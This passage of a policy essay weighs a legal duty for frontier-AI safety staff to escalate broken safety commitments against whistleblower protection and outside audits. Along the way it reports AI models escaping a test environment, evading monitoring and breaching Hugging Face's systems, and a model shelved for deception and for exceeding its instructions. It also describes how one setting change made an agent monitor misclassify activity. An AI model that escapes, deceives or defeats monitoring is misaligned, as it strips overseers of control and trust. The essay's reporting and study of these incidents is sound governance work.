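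Koniak objected to the old ethics rules because a duty left to the lawyer's discretion restrains nobody. The same objection applies to whistleblower rights. The people most willing to risk their careers will use such a right, and they don't always have the best evidence. Introducing Koch on the podcast, Labenz said that people with serious concerns have to weigh their options "almost entirely on their own". He cited an AIWI survey of employees at frontier developers, taken before California passed SB 53. About half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and most did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy. None was confident that a regulator would understand a report. Labenz did not say how many people answered, so the results may not be reliable.

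Someone who doubts her own judgement can easily talk herself out of using a right to escalate. A duty could give her a narrower question to answer, such as whether the company did what it had promised, and leave the directors to judge how much any failure matters. It would also fit how people already behave, since SEC figures cited by Koch show that more than 70 per cent of the whistleblowers who reach the agency had first raised the matter at work. Opponents reply that a duty would make colleagues more guarded, and the evidence from professions with such a duty is mixed.

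The last argument for requiring escalation is that a director who has received a dated report cannot later say that nobody told her. The in-house lawyers who fought the SEC's plan for written records conceded this point when they warned that plaintiffs would find the records useful. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignored signs of serious wrongdoing, and a report in the board's files is evidence of what they knew. The personal certification that *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* proposes would depend on similar evidence, because an executive who signed a false statement could otherwise say that she believed it.

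Written records can protect executives too. If an OpenAI employee had reported in writing that GPT-4 Turbo was about to skip its review, and the legal team had answered in writing, nobody would have had to argue later about what the lawyers had said.

### A model duty in five parts

The draft below adapts Part 205 for the covered employees of large frontier developers, as SB 53 defines them.

| Part | Draft rule | Change from Part 205 |
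|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An employee must report credible evidence if a competent colleague in her field could not reasonably avoid concluding that the company is reasonably likely to have broken, to be breaking or to be about to break a commitment in its frontier AI framework that bears on catastrophic risk. | A broken commitment replaces a material violation of law. |
| First recipient | She reports to the executive responsible for safety by the end of the next working day. She may go straight to the independent directors if she reasonably believes that the executive would do nothing. | The safety executive replaces the chief legal officer, and a deadline replaces "forthwith". |
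| Required answer | The executive looks into the report and answers within five working days, or within 24 hours if harm may be imminent. The answer must lead her reasonably to believe that the company broke no commitment or has put the matter right. | The draft adds deadlines and drops the "colorable defence". |
| Next rung | If she has no adequate answer by the deadline, she reports by the end of the next working day to a committee of directors whom the company does not employ. They have the same time to answer. If their answer is also inadequate, she tells them and the executive why by the end of the next working day, and her duty ends. | The order is the same, with deadlines. |
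| Record | Everyone puts reports, answers and reasons in writing, and the company keeps them where the employee and the directors can read them. | Part 205 accepts a report in person or by telephone and requires no record. |

Only a broken commitment triggers the duty to escalate, because an employee can check for one by comparing a document with what happened. Under a broader trigger, she would have to predict a catastrophe. However, the duty does not cover dangers missing from the framework, and people would still disagree about which commitments bear on catastrophic risk.

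Charnock and colleagues chose the same kind of first recipient for their evaluators' findings and gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as an example. They also argue that escalation should not stop there, because such an executive may have reasons to play down a difficult finding or may lack the authority to make the company act on it.

The colorable defence makes sense for a company facing a lawsuit, but the draft drops it because a legal argument does not make an untested model safer. The draft also leaves out the SEC (2003) provision that lets junior lawyers fulfil their duty by reporting to a supervisor. That provision works because the supervisor is a lawyer under the same duty, whereas a tester's manager might run the product launch and have no duty to escalate.

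A rule for AI labs should keep unchanged Part 205's requirement that an executive who appoints someone to investigate a lawyer's report must still answer the lawyer. Without that requirement, an executive could start an inquiry and let it run until the model had been in use for months.

Part 205 sets no fixed number of days, so the deadlines have to come from elsewhere. The 24-hour limit comes from SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The five-working-day limit is a guess at how long a proper inquiry takes. Warnings can travel much faster where an organisation prepares for them. In its first year, CRITIC, the US government's channel for urgent intelligence, cut the time such messages took to reach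 the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified history cited by Hastings-Woodhouse.

She would also let any worried member of a technical team halt a model's training at once, then justify the decision to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within the hour. The draft omits this because Part 205 gives lawyers no power to stop a transaction.

SB 53 already requires developers to inform covered employees of their rights, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes a yearly written notice that employees acknowledge. The same notice could inform staff of the duty to escalate.

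### A skipped test, day by day

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. In its framework, the company promises to test whether each new model can evade the software that monitors the company's AI agents before the model goes into internal use. One Friday, engineers begin using a new model to write the company's code. On Monday, an evaluator looks for the test results to compare them with an older model's. She finds a note that a manager waived the test to save time, and a colleague confirms that nobody ran it.

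Given the note and her colleague's confirmation, no competent evaluator could reasonably conclude that the company had kept its promise, so she has a duty to report even if she suspects that the model would have passed. The table compares what must happen next with what SB 53 alone would require if she chose to use the company's anonymous channel on the Tuesday.

| By the end of | Under the model duty | Under SB 53 alone |
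|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, week 1 | The evaluator must report in writing to the head of safety. | She may report or stay silent. |
| Tuesday, week 2 | The head of safety must answer in writing. | The company owes her nothing yet. |
| Wednesday, week 2 | If the answer is inadequate, she must report to the independent directors. | She may go to the Attorney General, as she could from the start. |
| Wednesday, week 3 | The directors must answer in writing. | The company still owes her nothing. |
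| Thursday, week 3 | If their answer is inadequate, she must tell them and the head of safety why. Her duty then ends. | She has no further step to take. |
| One month after her report | The process has ended. | The company must send her its first update. |
| Three months after her report | The process has ended. | The company must have shared her report and its response with its directors. |

On the second Tuesday, the head of safety replies that the older model passed the test, the new one is similar, and the team will test it next month. He has admitted that the company broke its commitment, and he is leaving the untested model in use, so the evaluator could not reasonably accept his answer. Her duty would have ended if he had suspended the model until the team could test it, or had run the test at once and shown her a good result.

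She goes to the independent directors on Wednesday, nine days after she found the note. They can order the test, restrict the model or decide to accept the risk. If they accept it, she must explain in writing why she disagrees. The model duty does not require her to then take the matter to the Attorney General, but she may, and SB 53 protects her if she does.

Nine days is a long time to leave an untested model working on a company's own code. The 24-hour deadline would not help, because a missing test is not evidence that harm is imminent. The duty also doesn't require the company to suspend the model while the head of safety looks into her report.

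Under SB 53 alone, a determined evaluator could move faster. The company has broken its framework, so she could call the Attorney General on Monday afternoon. But she could also decide that one waived test was not worth an argument with the manager who waived it. She would break no rule by saying nothing, and the directors might never find out.

The state probably would not find out from the company either. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models (Mayer Brown, 2025). If nobody ran the test, the summary might contain nothing about it. The company would not have to file an incident report unless the model later caused one of the incidents that SB 53 lists.

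## The case for protecting safety staff without binding them

Most current proposals on AI whistleblowing would leave the evaluator who found the waived test free to say nothing. Their supporters, like supporters of a reporting duty, believe staff see dangers before anyone else does. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, backed a federal bill because employees have "firsthand knowledge of practices that may jeopardize public safety" (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). But the bill's supporters think staff stay silent mainly because they fear retaliation, so they want the law to make reporting safe and easy and to leave the decision to the employee.

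### From the Right to Warn letter to the current proposals

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that their confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues recount that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

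The letter asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to support open criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. It also asked them not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. It did not ask anyone to make warnings compulsory. A duty to warn would have done little for Kokotajlo, who had already decided to speak and needed protection from the consequences.

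A year later, experts advising California's governor pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking the law (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of a wider range of risks. SB 53 closed part of this gap by making large developers' safety frameworks binding.

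The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explained the reasoning behind this approach in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before California passed SB 53. The paper treats whistleblower law as an inexpensive way for the government to gather information. Employees sometimes learn of serious risks that the public does not know about, and each obstacle the law removes makes them a little more likely to report those risks, with little burden on the industry. LawAI also noted that the idea had gained the support of some prominent opponents of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A law that penalised individual researchers would probably have less support.

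*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators published by AIWI in July 2026, cites research finding that whistleblowers expose 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, against 16.5 per cent for internal audits. Those figures show that insiders' reports are valuable, but not how many more insiders would report if the law protected them better, or whether a duty to report would increase the number further.

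Ganz and Koch also say that the main deterrent to reporting is the belief that nobody will act. They want authorities to set deadlines like those in the EU's whistleblowing directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. A duty to report might make an employee come forward even if she expects nothing to happen, but only an obligation on the recipient would give her reason to expect otherwise. The model duty adapted from Part 205 also sets deadlines for recipients, so the two approaches overlap on this point.

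### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. A House version had one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a breach of federal law connected with AI. They could also report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of victims, so the researcher with the biological-weapon result would not have to work out whether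 more than 50 people might be harmed. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says good faith is enough, but the bill requires a reasonable belief.

The researcher could report to her supervisor, a colleague she reasonably believes has authority to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", a term the Institute for Law & AI thinks may not include members of Congress.

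If her employer retaliated, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and then sue in federal court if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. She would only have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

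Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, but want to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost any response and argue that the employee had no protection. The phrase also causes trouble for someone who reports early. If the researcher tells her manager about the result on the day she gets it, the company cannot yet have failed to respond. Part 205 has a similar test, but it decides only when a lawyer must go further up the ladder, not whether she should have made her first report.

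The bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law. An employee who reported that her company had ignored its framework under California's SB 53 would have federal protection only if she could also point to a danger or a federal violation. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to breaches of state AI laws.

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no activity since. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always aims to pass. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate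 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The whistleblower amendment does not appear to have become law by early December.

Other bills could include similar protections. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026), would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

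### Blame and defensive reports

Nobody appears to have proposed binding safety staff individually, so supporters of protection have not had to argue against it at length. They would probably draw their objections from their own complaints about SB 53 and from lawyers' arguments against Part 205.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that companies should be responsible for disclosing catastrophic risks, and criticizes SB 53 for leaving disclosure to a poorly defined group of employees. A personal duty to report would also penalize those employees for staying silent. If a manager waived a test and the model later caused harm, the company could blame an evaluator who had read a note about the waiver and kept quiet.

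Careful drafting could limit this. A dated report would show that the evaluator had met her duty, and legislators could set a fine for executives who failed to answer it. The vague definition of a covered employee is a harder problem. An engineer who guards model weights may not know whether SB 53 covers her. For now, that uncertainty matters mainly if she reports a danger and the company punishes her. Under a reporting duty, she could be penalized for breaking a rule she didn't know applied to her. The law would have to make developers tell each employee in writing whether the duty applied to her.

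A law that penalises silence but not needless reports encourages staff to report everything. If the head of safety received forty reports a month and had to answer each within five working days, a report of a real emergency could get the same hurried reply as one filed only to protect its author.

The model duty's high threshold is meant to prevent this by letting employees safely leave doubtful cases alone. The auditors' record is mildly reassuring, since the SEC receives fewer than ten section 10A notices a year. But those notices come only after a board has failed to act, and they don't show how many reports auditors first make to managers. An anxious employee may also distrust the threshold, because someone else will apply it after something has gone wrong.

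### Meetings and written records

The bar's main objection to noisy withdrawal was that executives would stop confiding in their lawyers. At an AI developer, a product manager who wants to launch before the tests finish might likewise leave the safety team out of the meeting. Engineers might discuss awkward matters on a walk outside instead of in the company's chat system. The evaluator in the earlier example learned of the skipped test from a note, and a manager might not have written that note if he had known it would oblige her to report him. Research could suffer too, because people often need to share odd results with colleagues before they understand them.

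This objection is weaker for test results than for decisions. A company can choose what to tell its lawyer, but it cannot learn what a model can do without testing it, and the testers will know the results. Managers have much more control over who learns why a launch went ahead or which executives had seen the results. A tester may need that information to judge whether the company kept its commitments.

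Protection alone gives managers some reason to be guarded with staff, since any covered employee may call the Attorney General. Companies also shut out people they distrust even when no reporting duty applies, as OpenAI did when it removed Labenz from its red team. While reporting is optional, a manager can favour staff with a reputation for discretion. That reputation would matter less if every covered employee had to report, although the manager could still turn to people the duty didn't cover.

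Legislators could tackle missing records by requiring a developer to log every test it commits to in its framework, with the result and the name of anyone who waives the test. A blank entry would then be a breach in itself. They could not do the same for conversations, so a reporting duty would probably make conversations with safety staff less candid. Nobody appears to have measured how large this effect is at an AI developer.

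### Penalties for people who can still lose their jobs

Under a duty to report, staff would also be punished for staying silent even when they had good reason to fear dismissal. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues may not be able to tell who is right, so her dismissal could still make them afraid to raise concerns.

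Dismissal hurts some employees much more than others. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether double back pay would include equity that an employee had not yet fully earned. An employee on a work visa could lose her right to stay in the United States along with her job. She would therefore risk more by carrying out the same duty than a citizen with savings would.

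Congress could enact a duty and protection together, as it did in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the Act's protection for employees worked badly at first. Gitau and colleagues recount that two senators complained that the Department of Labor's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. In many of the dismissed cases, the employee worked for a public company's private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after the Act. An employee whom the law required to report during those years might have had no protection.

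That history supports enacting both the protection and the duty, but delaying the duty until the protection has been shown to work. AIWI's proposed amendments would help make it effective. If an employer punished someone within 90 days of her report, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer could rebut it. California has already adopted this rule. A visa holder who could credibly show that retaliation had put her status at risk could stay and work for up to two years while her complaint continued.

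### Reports that are part of the job

Lawyers call what an employee says as part of her work "duty speech", and some laws do not protect it. Ganz and Koch warn that such laws are a poor fit for safety staff, because developers pay them to find and report dangers. Suppose the researcher sends her manager her usual test report, with the biological-weapon result on the first page, and he dismisses her a week later. The company could argue that she was only doing her job and had never blown the whistle.

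A mandatory duty could strengthen that argument. If the law requires her to tell the directors about a broken commitment, writing to them also becomes part of her job. In a state that does not protect duty speech, she could lose protection she would have had if she had written by choice.

Legislators could prevent this with one clause protecting a report whether or not the employee's job or the law required her to make it. California's general whistleblower law already protects reports of violations this way. SB 53's extra protection for reports of catastrophic danger applies only to people responsible for dealing with such risks, so a court would probably reject the argument that reports made as part of that work are unprotected. The federal bill has no clause on reports that employees are required to make, and anyone who added a reporting duty to the bill would need to write one.

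### The gaps in current protection

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) tested an early draft of SB 53 with a hypothetical model that gives very effective help with making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. An employee who reported the model would probably have had no protection, however many people were at risk. The final law still leaves conventional explosives off its list of weapons. It lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries from more than 100 to more than 50, but the harm must come from a single incident. The law could therefore exclude a model that might kill hundreds of people one at a time. LawAI fears that employees who cannot estimate the casualties will say nothing.

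LawAI prefers the standard of a "substantial and specific" danger, which already protects federal employees. This broad standard works well for protecting employees who report, but it would work badly as the trigger for a duty to report, because an employee would have to guess which dangers she could be penalised for ignoring. A law that both protected and bound safety staff would need a broad test for protection and a narrower one for the duty, such as a broken commitment.

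The early draft of SB 53 also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI thought close to ideal. Bommasani and colleagues noted that wider coverage can improve accountability but may require developers to set up extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. Developers often use contractors to test their models, so leaving contractors out excludes some of the people best placed to see problems.

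The federal bill includes contractors but defines an employer as someone who pays the person doing the work. It would therefore not protect an unpaid volunteer such as Labenz from the developer. It also would not protect the staff of an independent evaluation organisation, who might discover that a developer had published only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to a law that protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing, although the government does not employ them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which makes this gap more important.

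AIWI also wants penalties that a large developer would notice, unlike California's $10,000 fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible, with up to a year in prison, or five years in the most serious cases.

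AIWI's publications differ on whether the law should protect employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if earlier reports had failed, the usual channels would be futile, or the danger was serious and imminent. Ganz and Koch, two of those colleagues, advise against such a rule in their own guide because the United States has no precedent for it. The Right to Warn signatories asked companies for a similar protection in 2024, but California's SB 53 does not provide it.

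## The case for binding the company and using outside auditors

Whistleblower protection and an escalation duty both depend on an employee acting against the wishes of the company that pays her. Another approach is to bind the company and its directors and have outside auditors check on them. On this view, an employee cannot give the public an independent account of her employer's safety, just as a bookkeeper cannot certify her employer's accounts. Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. OpenAI supports the general approach, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common rules on developers' transparency and accountability, and for public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments.

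### Safety staff under the auditors' independence rules

The auditors' independence rules cover money, hiring, self-review and job moves. Safety staff would fail nearly all of them.

An accountant may not own shares in a company she audits. AI developers such as Anthropic often pay their staff partly in shares, and a safety researcher who holds them could lose money if her finding delays a profitable launch. A disaster would cost her money too, but it is less certain and further off than the launch. Some people resist that pressure, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI. The ban on owning shares applies even to honest auditors, because outsiders can't tell which auditors are honest.

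A public company's audit committee chooses the auditor and sets its fee. A safety researcher's job and pay usually depend on managers, one of whom may also be responsible for the launch date. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how much power an employer has over such staff, whoever was right about the reasons.

Audit firms may not keep the books of companies they audit, but many safety staff both build safeguards and test them. A researcher who spends three months training a model to refuse dangerous questions and then measures how often it refuses is evaluating her own work. Staff who only run tests are more independent, but they still judge the work of close colleagues.

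Auditors have a cooling-off rule for taking jobs with clients, but no similar rule stops a safety researcher from moving straight to the product team. If she hopes for a job there, she has the same reason to review a launch leniently as an auditor who hopes to become the client's finance director.

These failures are a good reason not to let safety staff certify to the public that a model is safe, but a much weaker reason not to make them report what they know. An in-house lawyer also depends on her employer for her salary and can lose her job if she annoys the chief executive, yet Part 205 binds her. She has to tell the directors what she found, not give outsiders an impartial opinion of the company, and the directors can consider her interests when they decide how far to believe her.

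### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A developer may instead follow a federal regime that the state's emergency management agency accepts as equivalent, if that regime also includes independent audits.

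The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

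The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies away. The Act does not mention interviews with staff. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the audit report must contain:

- A description of whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, public reports and statements about risk.
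- Any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement.
- A detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to carry out its commitments and given them the power to do so.
- The names of the people who worked on the audit, their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest.
- The lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

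Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted version online and to give that version to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify what it removed. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The Act does not require the developer to give the state an unredacted audit report, but it exempts any that the state holds from public-records requests.

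A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For any company large enough for the audit rule to cover, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The auditor also has less leverage than a financial auditor, because an Illinois developer can keep releasing models after a damning audit.

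The Act also has fewer safeguards for the auditor's independence than federal securities law. It lets the developer's managers choose the auditor, rather than requiring its directors to do so. It doesn't require partner rotation or a cooling-off period, and it has no list of banned services. A firm that earned large fees for helping to write the framework might have a "financial interest" in the developer, but the Act doesn't define the term. It also doesn't create an equivalent of the PCAOB to license auditors and inspect their work. Its penalties apply to developers, not to auditors who miss something.

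METR calls the audit procedural because the Act does not direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing each model's knowledge of pathogens and holding back any model that scores above 80. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, reported the score and obeyed the limit, but she does not have to ask whether the limit should have been 40. A financial auditor doesn't judge whether a business is good either, but she measures its accounts against accounting principles that the company did not write. The Illinois developer must cover ten topics in its framework, including how it sets thresholds and what safeguards it applies, but it chooses the thresholds itself.

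The company may also choose which promises the auditor examines. OpenAI has the *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting its legal obligations and the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently and covers practices beyond what the law requires. A court might hold OpenAI to both, but OpenAI could argue that the auditor has to check only the first.

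The audit does not directly cover the Act's provisions on incident reports and whistleblowers. An auditor would come across them mainly through the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. She could therefore give the developer a clean report without asking whether anyone had used its anonymous channel or what happened to anyone who did.

The Act also gives the auditor no duty to report to the state. Under section 10A, a financial auditor must notify the SEC within days if the company does not. In Illinois, the auditor delivers its report to the developer, and only the developer has to send anything on. An auditor who finds something alarming halfway through has no statutory duty to warn the Attorney General, or even the developer's directors. The Act doesn't forbid a warning, and the state must set up a way for members of the public to report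 critical safety incidents. But the developer may have imposed confidentiality terms, and the Act's whistleblower section appears to protect only the developer's own staff.

If a manager waives a promised test in February 2028 and the auditor delivers its report on 15 December, the state might not receive a redacted copy until mid-January 2029, about 11 months after the waiver. Adding a duty modelled on section 10A would be fairly simple, since the Act already names the two state bodies that would receive the notice. Deciding which deviations were serious enough to require notice would be harder.

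### What companies must report before and after harm

Developers must report some events to the authorities without waiting for an audit. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

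Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. According to METR, the EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The other deadlines are two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

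The exception in the state laws is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which a company may have to report before anyone is harmed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, evaded monitoring and compromised Hugging Face's systems. But if nobody was injured, Illinois's definition would require OpenAI to report such an event only if the models had used deception to subvert its controls, had done so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions beyond the 72-hour reporting deadline.

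The Institute for Law & AI complains that SB 53 does not require a company to disclose a catastrophic danger it knows about before the harm occurs. The complaint is partly right. The researcher's finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is not an incident, so the company does not have to report it when she finds it. But when a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Omitting her finding could make that summary misleading, which the state laws also forbid.

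So the company would probably have to disclose something, but it could wait until the day of the release, when outsiders have no time to object. It could also redact details that might help someone build the weapon. If the company kept the model for its own use, the finding should reach the state in a confidential summary, normally within three months. A legislature could get an earlier warning by requiring notice whenever a test result crosses a danger threshold in the company's framework. But companies write those thresholds, and a duty to notify the state of each crossing would give them a reason to set the thresholds higher.

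### Internal auditors and embedded assessors

A yearly audit shows directors what has already happened. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed that each developer have a permanent internal team to check how well the company manages risk. The team's head would report directly to the board's audit committee, and senior managers would not be allowed to interfere with the team's work.

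Schuett argues that many directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. A head of research whose career would benefit from a launch may play down the risks. Under Schuett's proposal, a chief risk officer would still report the level of risk to the board, but a chief auditor would tell the directors how far to trust that report, for example by warning them that the method behind it was flawed. Staff could also take concerns to the audit team, which would have no stake in a launch.

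Internal audit is common outside AI labs. Schuett found internal audit teams at Alphabet, Microsoft, large banks and airlines, and the EU requires banks to have them. He found no public sign of one at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic in 2023. In a survey of 51 experts that he cites, 86 per cent agreed that developers like these should have one, but he acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits he describes. Those benefits also depend on whether the team's members are willing to find fault.

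Embedded assessors work for an outside organisation, which puts them further from the developer's managers. Charnock and colleagues describe two trials in 2026. In March, one evaluator from METR spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR thought someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot this. Another bug had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

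In July and August, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the agreement let OpenAI redact almost any non-public information from their report. Outsiders can find faults that a company's own staff have missed, as the Anthropic trial shows, but the OpenAI investigation shows how much they depend on the terms the company grants them.

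Charnock and colleagues would strengthen those terms with several of the auditors' rules. Assessors would disclose conflicts of interest, keep editorial control of their reports and take no payment tied to their findings. They might also rotate between assignments and wait before joining a developer they had assessed or one of its rivals. Charnock and colleagues concede that the pool of qualified people is small, so strict rules could leave too few assessors. A permanent assessor may also grow close to the staff she sees every day.

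The table applies the auditors' four tests to each kind of reviewer.

| Test | Safety staff | Internal audit team | Embedded assessors, as proposed | Illinois auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Salary from the developer, often with shares | Salary from the developer, perhaps with shares | No significant commercial ties, and no pay tied to findings | No financial interest, and no fee tied to results |
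| Hiring | Managers | The developer, but managers may not interfere with the team's work | Agreement between the developer and the outside organisation | The developer; the Act does not say who within it |
| Own work | Often | No, it reviews other teams' risk management | No, they test the developer's systems | No specific rule |
| Job moves | No waiting period | No waiting period proposed | Waiting period suggested | No rule |

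### Board committees and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Both kinds of reviewer need a board that will act on what they find. OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described it as overseeing major model releases. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI therefore pays both the staff who make the recommendations and the leaders who decide on them.

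Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees were given the job of choosing some of the company's directors. That is different from reviewing a particular test result. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues named the Trust and OpenAI's committee as bodies to which assessors could take serious or unresolved concerns. They add that such a body is useful only if it is independent enough and can compel the company to act.

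A company's own process can stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them accurately what it had done. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that the company's tests also found more deception than in the previous model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back.

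The case is evidence for relying on companies. Staff found a problem, people with the power to act learned of it, and OpenAI gave up a flagship launch shortly before its developer conference, although no law in force required it to.

The case is less helpful on what happens when managers want to go ahead, since the decision-makers here accepted the result. An escalation duty is meant for the evaluator whose head of safety tells her that the team will run the test next month. The Milwaukee Sun's account also doesn't mention any involvement by the board's committee or an outside assessor. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, and its chief executive had called for slower AI development earlier that month, so the case is a poor guide to what the company would do in a quieter year.

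OpenAI also set the threshold that the model did not reach, and it can change that threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to its critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The new version may well be stricter, but OpenAI also decides how strict it is.

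The decision concerned release to users, not use inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe in both settings, but described the "extremely high bar" as the standard for shipping to users. The public learned of the decision from a Wall Street Journal report, which OpenAI then confirmed. The state laws require a public report when a developer releases a model, so there may never be one for a model that the company shelves or keeps for its own engineers.

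### What the company does not know

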